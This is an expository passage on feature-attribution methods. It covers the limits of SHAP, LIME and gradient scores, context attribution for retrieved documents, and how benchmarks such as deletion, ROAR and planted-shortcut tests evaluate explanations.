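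### Documents in the prompt and facts from training

Many systems find relevant documents and put them in the prompt before a language model answers. Context attribution estimates which passages influenced the answer, often by deleting each one in turn. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model runs are needed to approximate the effects of all these deletions at once. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model on prompts and responses, which can then explain an answer without running the original model again. Such a method can find only associations between prompts and responses, and cannot test what the language model would have done with a different prompt.

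Deleting a passage also changes the output little if the model learned the same fact in training, so the passage gets a low score even if it fully supports the answer. Shapley values can share credit between two passages that repeat each other, but not between a passage and the model's training, because no coalition removes what the model learned in training.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by training models further on relevant documents and comparing how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. They count this as a failure, since the passages support the answer equally well before and after training. That is right if the scores are used to check evidence,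 but if they are used to find out whether the model needed a passage, a lower score after training may be correct. The extra training could also have changed how the model uses documents in general.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replace a fact instead of deleting it. They change a date or other value throughout the documents and ask the model the question again. The model used the documents if its new answer contains the false value, and relied on its training if it repeats the original. Across six fairly small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from training. In the four models that cited sources consistently, 89% to 100% of the answers from training still included a citation.

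Abbas and colleagues then checked whether attribution methods could identify such answers without this test, using a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing the probability of the disputed word with and without the documents averaged 0.79, but they judge even that too inaccurate to act on.

The result of their own test also depends on the replacement. For one model with about 7 billion parameters, 4.6% of answers came from training when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% did when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may follow a document with a plausible error and ignore one with an absurd date, so neither figure measures how often it ignores unaltered documents.

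## What a score implies about the model's behaviour

Raising a feature that has a positive SHAP score does not necessarily raise the model's output, and a feature with a score of zero can still matter. People who read SHAP explanations tend to assume otherwise, but a model with one input is enough to show both points.

Suppose a model has one input, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and the corresponding outputs are 0, 5 and 1. If each input is equally common in the background data, the average output is 2. The score at an input of 1 is then 5 − 2 = +3, which is positive only because the output is above average. Raising the input to 2 lowers the output by 4, and lowering it to 0 lowers the output by 5.

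The next table keeps the output at 1 fixed and varies the other two.

| Outputs at 0, 1 and 2 | Score at an input of 1 | Change in output if the input rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 1 | +3 | −4 |
| −8, 5, 9 | +3 | +4 |
| 18, 5, 1 | −3 | −4 |
| 9, 5, 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 0 | +4 |

The first two models have the same score but respond in opposite ways when the input rises. The last two both have a score of zero, although their outputs depend entirely on the input, because a zero here means only that the output equals the average.

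Researchers do read scores in these ways. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility rule "had no effect" on a measure of patients' survival.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem in the table is general. Their theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties:

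- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background. This is the efficiency rule under another name.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is what it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP with the marginal rule has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients. For a model of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, they leave only one possible score for each feature:

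φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ

The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around the case and that some of the background, even a single training case, lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models includes models that behave in any way we choose inside the neighbourhood and follow straight lines outside it. Reasonably large neural networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, meet this second condition because they can reproduce any function made of connected straight pieces.

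Now suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near one case, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". The user applies some rule that takes the scores and picks a description, perhaps partly at random. The rule's specificity is the probability that it picks the first description when that one is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it picks the second when that one is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over every model that fits the description. The theorem states that

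specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, and always picking the first description achieves 1 and 0. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination than such guesses.

The proof constructs two models that no such rule can tell apart.

1. Take a model whose output rises with the feature inside the neighbourhood and does not depend on any other feature.
2. Tilt the line outside the neighbourhood. This changes the model's average output but nothing near the case.
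3. Keep tilting until the feature's score, which is the output at the case minus the average, reaches some chosen number, such as zero.
4. Do the same with a model whose output falls inside the neighbourhood.

Both models now have the same score for this feature and zero for all the others, so any rule based on these scores must give the same answer for both. In the table above, changing the output at 0 had the same effect.

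Any summary of a complicated model will give some pairs of different models the same numbers. This result is stronger because the two models differ in exactly the respect the user asked about. SHAP scores can fail to show whether the output is sensitive to a feature even for very small changes, because they still depend on the model's outputs far from the case. The gradient, which is the model's slope at the case, always shows this for a small enough change.

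A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study a family of simple models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, the score has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of these models. Their proof assumes that the average background input is zero, though the formal statement omits this condition. Under this assumption, if a is 1, n is 2 and the average of x² is 0.75, the score at x = 1 is −0.75 even though the output is rising.

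### SHAP, gradients and LIME on eight data sets

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks trained on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test cases per network.

They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the true change in output. This gave the right answers to two questions: whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then checked how well each method's scores predicted these answers.

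SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, an averaged version of gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On image data, every method was close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be fairly simple, so that the slope at an input is a good guide to how the output changes a little further away.

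The comparison suits methods that look only at small changes. The version of LIME in the comparison was also a linear fit to small random changes in the features, without the bins that LIME's software uses by default.

Another weakness of the test of direction is that it treated a high SHAP score as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model, the score is the feature's weight times the feature's difference from its average, so the score and the weight have opposite signs when the feature is below average. The test would therefore do badly even on a linear model, although dividing the score by that difference gives the exact weight. Part of SHAP's poor result comes from treating the score's sign as the direction of the feature's effect. But people do interpret scores this way, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite work that uses them to choose which features to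 adjust to make outcomes fairer.

The theorem does not depend on this reading, because it covers every rule, including those that take account of the feature's value. But it does not apply to someone who knows that the model is linear, or who has other information that rules out most of the alternatives. Bilodeau and colleagues prove it only for the marginal version of SHAP, although they expect something similar for the conditional one. The theorem also concerns what would happen if a feature changed. The scores still add up to the difference between a prediction and the average.

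### Querying the model instead

Anyone who can query the model can answer a what-if question by making the change and running the model again, as occlusion does. In the one-input example, this takes one query.

It takes more queries to show that a feature makes no difference anywhere in a range. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple procedure that tries random values in the range and reports a dependence if the output changes enough at any of them. It never reports a dependence that does not exist. If the output does change by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, the probability of finding this with n queries is at least

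1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five queries find the change with a probability of about 92%. But varying ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of features. The user also needs a value for L, which is hard to obtain for a large network.

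As with other perturbation methods, a changed input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for it may then be a poor guide to how a real applicant would fare.

### When the only relevant feature scores zero

The score of a yes-or-no feature can mislead in fewer ways. If the feature does not interact with others, its score is positive exactly when its current value gives a higher output than the alternative. This is not guaranteed when features interact. The low-income loan applicant, for example, gets 2.5 points for her savings, although they make no difference to the model's output.

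Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang use cases like this to make a logical objection in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They call a set of features sufficient if keeping them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, and a feature relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. For the applicant who scored 60, income and savings are sufficient together but not alone, so both are relevant and home ownership is not.

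The smallest counterexample comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*. It is a decision tree with two yes-or-no features:

- If the first feature is 1, the output is 1.
- If the first feature is 0 and the second is 1, the output is 1.5.
- If both are 0, the output is −0.5.

The case to explain has both features at 1, so its output is 1. The first feature alone guarantees this output. The second makes no difference as long as the first stays at 1, so it is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally common, the value function is as follows.

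| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| First | 1 |
| Second | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The first feature is the only relevant one, but its Shapley value is zero because it raises the average by 0.25 when we reveal it first and lowers it by 0.25 when we reveal it second. The irrelevant second feature adds 0.5 when we reveal it first and nothing when we reveal it second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

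Both numbers are correct averages, but a score of zero does not mean that a feature has no influence. Changing the first feature alone moves the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing the second alone leaves it unchanged.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* gives a larger example in which a college predicts how many activities each student will join. The prediction is 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it is 4 for arts students from non-urban homes, 7 for arts students from urban homes, and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban home, honours status guarantees the prediction of 1, but its Shapley value is 0. Her urban home gets 0.08 and her field of study gets −0.5.

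Changing the 4 and 7 to 2 and 3 raises the value of her honours status from 0 to 0.28, making it the most important feature. The change affects only arts students outside the honours programme, who differ from her in at least two ways. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, trace the fault to this dependence on the model's outputs for distant, unrelated cases. The proof of the impossibility theorem uses the same dependence by tilting the line outside the neighbourhood.

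Marques-Silva and Huang examined every non-constant function with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output to find out how common such problems are. In more than 99% of these functions, an irrelevant feature could get a non-zero score. In more than 55%, it could get a larger score than a relevant one, and in 1.9% it could get the largest score. There was no function in which every relevant feature scored zero and every irrelevant one got a non-zero score.

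### Are numerical class labels to blame?

A defender of SHAP could reply that these examples treat class labels as numbers. If 1, 1.5 and −0.5 were codes for three types of loan, their average would be meaningless, and different codes would produce different scores.

We can test this reply by recording 1 when the tree's output matches its output for our case, and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 whenever the first feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. The first feature now gets a score of 0.5 and the second gets 0, so the problem disappears.

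If a model outputs only 0 and 1, a feature that guarantees the prediction cannot score zero unless the model always returns the same output. Suppose the prediction is 1. Once we know this feature, the average output is 1 whatever else we know. The average could not have been above 1 before, so revealing the feature never lowers it, and revealing it first must raise it. In the small tree, the positive and negative changes could cancel only because some outputs were above the prediction and others were below it.

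But people usually apply SHAP to a probability or another numerical score, and the reply does not defend that use. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance of repayment whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, it predicts 90% if the second is 1 and 10% if the second is 0. For someone with both features equal to 1, the Shapley values are again zero for the first feature and 10 percentage points for the second. Here the outputs are real quantities that it makes sense to average.

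Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) answer the objection in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. They show that for any number of inputs from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no classifier for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. They also give examples with numerical outputs. In one, two inputs range from −0.5 to 1.5, and the output equals the first input whenever that input is at least 0.5. At the point where both inputs are 1, raising the first raises the output at the same rate, while changing the second has no effect. Yet the first input gets a score of 0 and the second gets 0.5.

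That model has sudden jumps, so they construct another that is Lipschitz continuous, which means its output can change only at a limited rate. This second model has the same fault, and they argue that its corners can be smoothed away without removing the fault.

Some of the yes-or-no examples are less worrying than the small tree. In one kind, a switch determines which of two inputs the model returns. If both inputs are 1, the switch and the input it selects form a minimal sufficient set, so the switch is relevant even though it scores zero. Many readers would accept that score because flipping the switch alone would not change the output.

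These models, all artificial, show that a model's most influential feature can score near zero even when the model is smooth and its outputs are numerical. They do not show how often this happens in trained models.

### Scores based on what guarantees the prediction

Marques-Silva and his colleagues do not propose to give up Shapley values. They keep the formula and replace the value function with

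v(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

For numerical outputs, the user sets a tolerance, and S is sufficient if it keeps the output within that tolerance of the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this rule a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. In the small tree, the first feature scores 1 and the second scores 0. The rule also works for class labels, because it never averages them.

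These scores omit much of the information in ordinary SHAP scores. They are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. They also ignore the size of an effect, except through the tolerance. For the loan applicant who scored 60, income and savings each get 0.5, although losing her income would lower the output by 60 points and losing her savings would lower it by only 20. If we allow a tolerance of 20 points, income gets 1 and savings get 0. In a model with ten features, any of which could alone move the output beyond the tolerance, only the full set is sufficient, so every feature gets 0.1.

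The new scores are also hard to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard even for some logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, so they also describe a faster version, which applies the usual SHAP software to a yes-or-no function that indicates whether the model's output matches the prediction. In tests on six small trees that earlier work had used to show the fault, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the faster version never did. However, the faster version isn't guaranteed to avoid the fault, because SHAP can also produce misleading rankings for yes-or-no outputs.

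For larger models, Marques-Silva and colleagues built a tool called nuSHAP. It samples orders of features and checks sufficiency on a sample of cases, which can be the training data or a set of queries to the model. A set of features counts as sufficient if every case in the sample that shares its values has the same prediction.

In the lender's data, everyone with a home and savings scores 60, so those two features appear sufficient. With the training data as the sample, savings get 2/3, and income and home ownership get 1/6 each. As under the conditional rule, home ownership gets credit even though the model does not use it. The guarantee about irrelevant features therefore holds only relative to the sample.

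In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compare nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, giving both tools the same samples. They measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top three features. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small data set about irises, between 0.3 and 0.4 on census data about income, and 0 on handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools' results have essentially no correlation, but that claim is too strong for the iris data.

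They also argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. Their comparison does not establish this, because the tools measure different things and a disagreement between them does not show which answer suits the question. Users have good reason to prefer the new scores if they need to know which features guarantee a prediction, but not if they want to know how far each feature moved a risk estimate from the average.

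### Mistaking facts about the model for facts about the world

Many researchers read SHAP scores as findings about customers, patients or markets. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model.

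Most of the conclusions were that a feature has a positive or negative effect on the outcome, that one feature matters more than another, or that certain features matter most. One paper claimed that SHAP explanations show which smartphone features customers prefer. Another used them to infer which customers were likely to leave a company. A third claimed to have found what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly. One author recommended a machine-learning model combined with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary linear regression.

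To test such conclusions, Ragodos and colleagues simulated data in which each feature had a known linear effect on the outcome. They trained models on the data and checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction of the effects, their order, and the most important features. Both methods typically failed, even on direction, and did worse as the number of features grew. This happened even when the model predicted well and its features were independent and included every relevant one. Correlated features and less accurate models also affected the results.

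The sign of a SHAP score can give the wrong direction for a feature's effect, because in a linear model the score changes sign at the feature's average. Suppose a model has correctly learned that each extra thousand dollars of income adds 2 points to an outcome, and the average income is $30,000. Someone who earns $25,000 gets a score of −10 for income, which suggests that income lowers the outcome. If incomes are spread evenly around the average, the sign is misleading for half the people.

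Ranking features by score has a similar problem. Suppose each thousand dollars of income adds 2 points and each thousand dollars of savings adds 0.5. Someone with $1,000 more income and $10,000 more savings than average gets 2 points for income and 5 for savings, although a dollar of income adds four times as many points as a dollar of savings. Each score depends on how far the person is from average as well as how many points each dollar adds.

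Ragodos and colleagues find that several changes help, though none removes the problem completely. The most direct is to divide each SHAP score by the feature's difference from its average, which gives the correct effect in the linear example. This works badly for people close to the average, because both numbers are near zero and a small error in the score becomes a large error in the effect. Plotting the scores of many people against their incomes avoids this, since the points in the linear example fall on a line with a slope of 2. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also shows promise, but combining SHAP with LIME does not help.

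An estimate of how an outcome varies with a feature can be correct even if the feature doesn't cause the outcome. The advice to hotel managers assumes that improving whatever scored highly will make guests more satisfied. But if guests like newer hotels for their quiet rooms, and newer hotels also happen to have better gyms, a model could predict satisfaction from gym quality. Improving the gym at a noisy hotel would not make its rooms quieter, so guests might be no more satisfied.

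Ragodos and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses about the data, but not to confirm them. A hotel chain whose model gives gyms a high score could improve the gyms in some randomly chosen hotels, then compare guests' ratings of those hotels with ratings of the others.

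## Testing explanations against known answers

We can check any score for the loan applicant because we wrote the formula. Nobody has the correct scores for a neural network with millions of weights, and as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), we would not need to estimate them if we did. Even with a known formula, the correct score depends on which question we ask. The applicant's income scores 60 under occlusion, 50 with a zero baseline and 27.5 under the marginal rule. Most tests therefore check something weaker, such as whether the model uses the features that an explanation ranks highly.

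Asking people whether an explanation looks right is a poor substitute for testing it against a known answer. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the model relies on the road, a correct explanation highlights the road, but anyone who grades it against the outline of the car will mark it wrong.

### Deleting the most important pixels first

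Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that need no human judgement. The deletion test has four steps.

1. Rank the pixels of a photograph by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour, then the next highest, and so on, running the model each time.
3. Plot the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed.
4. Measure the area under the curve. A small area means that the probability fell quickly, which counts as a good explanation.

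The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Here a large area is better.

On the loan model, setting income to 0 first lowers the applicant's score from 60 to 0, while starting with savings lowers it to 40 and then 0. The deletion test therefore correctly favours ranking income first. It does worse on the model that approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor. Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that the first removal changes nothing in such a model, so whichever feature is removed first looks useless.

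A partly erased photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image is strange. It may also rise because of the restored region's shape. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network may classify an oval region on a plain background as a balloon, so they insert pixels into a blurred photograph instead.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a network by setting its weights by hand, so they knew which pixels it used. The network counts the pixels of certain colours. A second version also behaves erratically when an image contains an unfamiliar colour, as a trained network might when a patch of an image is erased. They ranked attribution methods by how well each found the pixels the network used, then checked whether the deletion and insertion tests gave the same ranking.

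| Network | Rank correlation with the truth: deletion | Rank correlation with the truth: insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Erratic on unfamiliar colours | 0.47 | 0.02 |

The insertion test ranked the methods no better than chance on the erratic network, and both tests were only roughly accurate even on the well-behaved one.

Another fault is circularity. A method tends to do well when the test removes features the same way the method does, so a better result on such a test does not show that the method describes the model better. Suppose a model's score is the sum of points for income and points for savings. An applicant gets 10 points for income and 8 for savings, while the average applicant gets 9 and 2. A method that compares her with zero ranks income first, and one that compares her with the average ranks savings first. If the test deletes features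 by setting them to zero, the score falls by 10 for income and 8 for savings, so the first method does better. If the test substitutes averages, the score falls by 1 and 6, so the second method does better.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that deletion gives better scores to maps that concentrate credit in a small area, while insertion gives better scores to maps that spread it out. This helps explain why the paper's own method did best on deletion and Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE, did well on insertion.

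### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues deal with unnatural inputs by retraining the model on them. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times.
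4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

The faster the accuracy falls, the better the explanation. As a control, they also removed pixels at random.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network was right 76.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced at random, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore happened because the network had not been trained on images like these, not because information was lost.

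Hooker and colleagues tested methods based on gradients, but not LIME or SHAP. On all three of their image collections, removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Squaring the scores, which moves pixels with strongly negative scores to the top of the ranking, made these methods slightly better than random. Two methods that add noise to the image many times did far better. One averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later applied ROAR to Deep SHAP on small photographs and found that accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

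The main objection to ROAR is that it measures the information in the data, while the explanation is supposed to describe one model. Zhou and colleagues give the case of a model that uses one feature when another would serve equally well. Removing the first feature doesn't increase the error after retraining, so ROAR gives a correct explanation a poor score. The lender's data show that it can also score a wrong explanation above a correct one. Here are the squared errors after retraining for two rankings of the features in f.

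| Features removed | Income, savings, home | Income, home, savings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| First two | 50 | 650 |
| All three | 675 | 675 |

The first ranking is correct for f, which uses savings and ignores home ownership. ROAR prefers the second because its errors rise sooner.

Hooker and colleagues recognise that accuracy may not fall until every copy of some information is removed, and they remove pixels in stages partly to reveal this. They also argue that when accuracy falls, the original model very likely used the removed inputs. But in the second ranking, the error jumps from 0 to 650 when we remove home ownership, which f never used. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR is about which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not to a specific prediction.

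ROAR has another problem with images, because the shape of the erased area can carry information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task where the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, and ROAR erases it. The retrained network can then read the answer from the position of the erased patch, so accuracy stays high and the explanation scores badly. Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the gap with a noisy blend that is hard to distinguish from the rest of the image. It also skips the retraining, which cuts the computation by up to 99%.

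The shape of the erased area can also make a bad explanation score well. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, erased half of each image in a collection of bird photographs without using a model to decide what to erase. When they erased scattered pixels, retrained networks were right 71% of the time. When they erased a single random rectangle, accuracy fell to 28%, probably because a network can fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing wing.

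Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from real attribution methods. Blurring cannot add any information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-scoring methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Their higher scores may therefore be partly due to the shape of their maps.

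### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid these problems by creating a case where they already know what the model uses. They can, for example, invent a data set in which only certain features predict the label, then train a model on it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built image data and models this way and found that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features.

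But a trained model may not use every feature the researcher planted. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge. Scoring explanations against the planted features would have penalised one that correctly ignored the centre.

Setting the weights by hand removes this doubt. Zhang and colleagues' colour-counting network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, and every pixel in the coloured patches affects its output equally. Deep SHAP found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. LIME's success depended on how the software divided the image into segments. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when their baseline was the true background, a very dark grey, and failed when it was pure black. The two shades are hard to tell apart by eye, and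 nobody knows the true baseline for an ordinary photograph.

Zhou and colleagues still trained the network, but forced it to use the planted feature. They randomly reassigned the labels of bird photographs so that nothing about the birds could predict the labels, then altered the photographs in one class, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the colours. Any network that achieved high accuracy had to be using the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy.

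Zhou and colleagues then measured how much of the total attribution fell inside the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods, which included LIME and plain gradients. On average it put 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, where evenly spread scores would have put 40%. It did well with watermarks but less well with other alterations, and it did better with conspicuous watermarks than with faint ones. Its poorer performance on faint watermarks is a serious weakness, because people most need help finding what they cannot see themselves. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first train a model that must use a known feature and check that their explanation method finds it.

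### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Developers often use explanations to find shortcuts, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray that predicts the diagnosis. In most tests, the researcher knows what the shortcut is and where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how well explanations work when the user does not know this, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

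Researchers planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as clean if it moved fewer than 10%. They then explained both kinds of model with four gradient-based methods and compared the resulting maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

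For the tag on hand X-rays, maps from models that relied on it were fairly close to the correct answer, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81. But maps from clean models, which did not rely on the tag, also resembled that answer, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a clean model relied on it. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

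A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without it. On those X-rays, three of the four methods gave quite different maps for the two kinds of model, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. This is of little use to such a user, who has no clean model for comparison and no reason to connect the difference with a tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for the flawed model was 4 without explanations and 3 with gradient maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who were warned, the median with gradient maps was again 3, not significantly different from the rating without explanations. Their median fell to 2 only with a different kind of tool, which tests whether a model relies on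 a concept that the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds with a different measure and argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all.

A later experiment raises doubts about even the successful cases. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. The networks trained in the first setting clearly used the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.92 on images with the same watermark pattern to 0.79 on images where watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs.

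Clark and colleagues then explained the predictions with five methods, including Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. All five highlighted the watermark in all three settings. Whether the test photograph had a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how much attribution that area received, while the training setting accounted for at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. In a well-known earlier case, researchers used one of these methods to conclude that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The highlighted watermark is weak evidence for that conclusion, although it may well be correct.

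Some of the credit given to the watermarks was probably correct, since they affected the outputs of even the networks trained without them. Those networks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half of the photographs had a watermark. Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of the attribution scores, which might have shown that only the first group used the watermark as evidence for a dog. Still, a developer who looked only at where the maps were bright could not have told the three kinds of network apart.

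*Hide and Seek* (2026) addresses this problem by planting a coloured block in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images and training a separate classifier at each rate. As the classifiers come to rely on the block, their accuracy on images without it falls. An explanation method passes if its scores for the real content of the images fall too, so highlighting the block every time would not be enough.

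### The Bank of England staff simulation

Tables of financial data pose a different problem because many of their columns are correlated. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino tested four common methods on such data in a 2026 simulation.

In one study, researchers generated data sets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. In one version the features were independent. In the other, most were weakly correlated, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.2, and a few were strongly correlated. The researchers fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They compared the top ten features with the true ranking and repeated everything 500 times.

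With independent features, the rank correlation with the true ranking was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect moved up.

These results are a good reason not to read such rankings as findings about borrowers or the economy. They are weaker evidence of whether the explanations described the models correctly, because the "true" ranking came from the weights that generated the data, and a fitted model need not follow those weights. As with Strobl and colleagues' forests, a high score for a feature with no effect of its own can be wrong about the data but partly right about the model. Separating the two kinds of error would require comparing each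 explanation with what its own model does.

OpenXAI, a benchmark suite that Chirag Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, includes synthetic and real data sets, trained models and measures of stability and fairness, so that researchers can compare explanation methods under the same conditions. One of its tests scores explanations of a logistic regression against the fitted model's coefficients. But coefficients are the right answer only for a method meant to measure slopes. A SHAP score also depends on how far the feature's value is from its average, so a correctly computed SHAP ranking can differ from the ranking of the coefficients and score lower as a result.

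### When methods disagree about the same prediction

When they have no correct answer to check against, many users try several methods and hope they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They cared whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

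Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, news articles and photographs, and found that agreement between methods varied widely. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when both scored the same patches. It was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which average gradients in different ways and score single pixels. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

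Some of these measures can understate or overstate agreement. If two methods' lists are identical except that one has an extra word at the top, every other word is shifted down a place and the agreement on positions is zero. The measure of shared features can be too high when there are few features to choose from. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features on COMPAS data, and any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so agreement could not fall below 60% however much the methods differed.

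Researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

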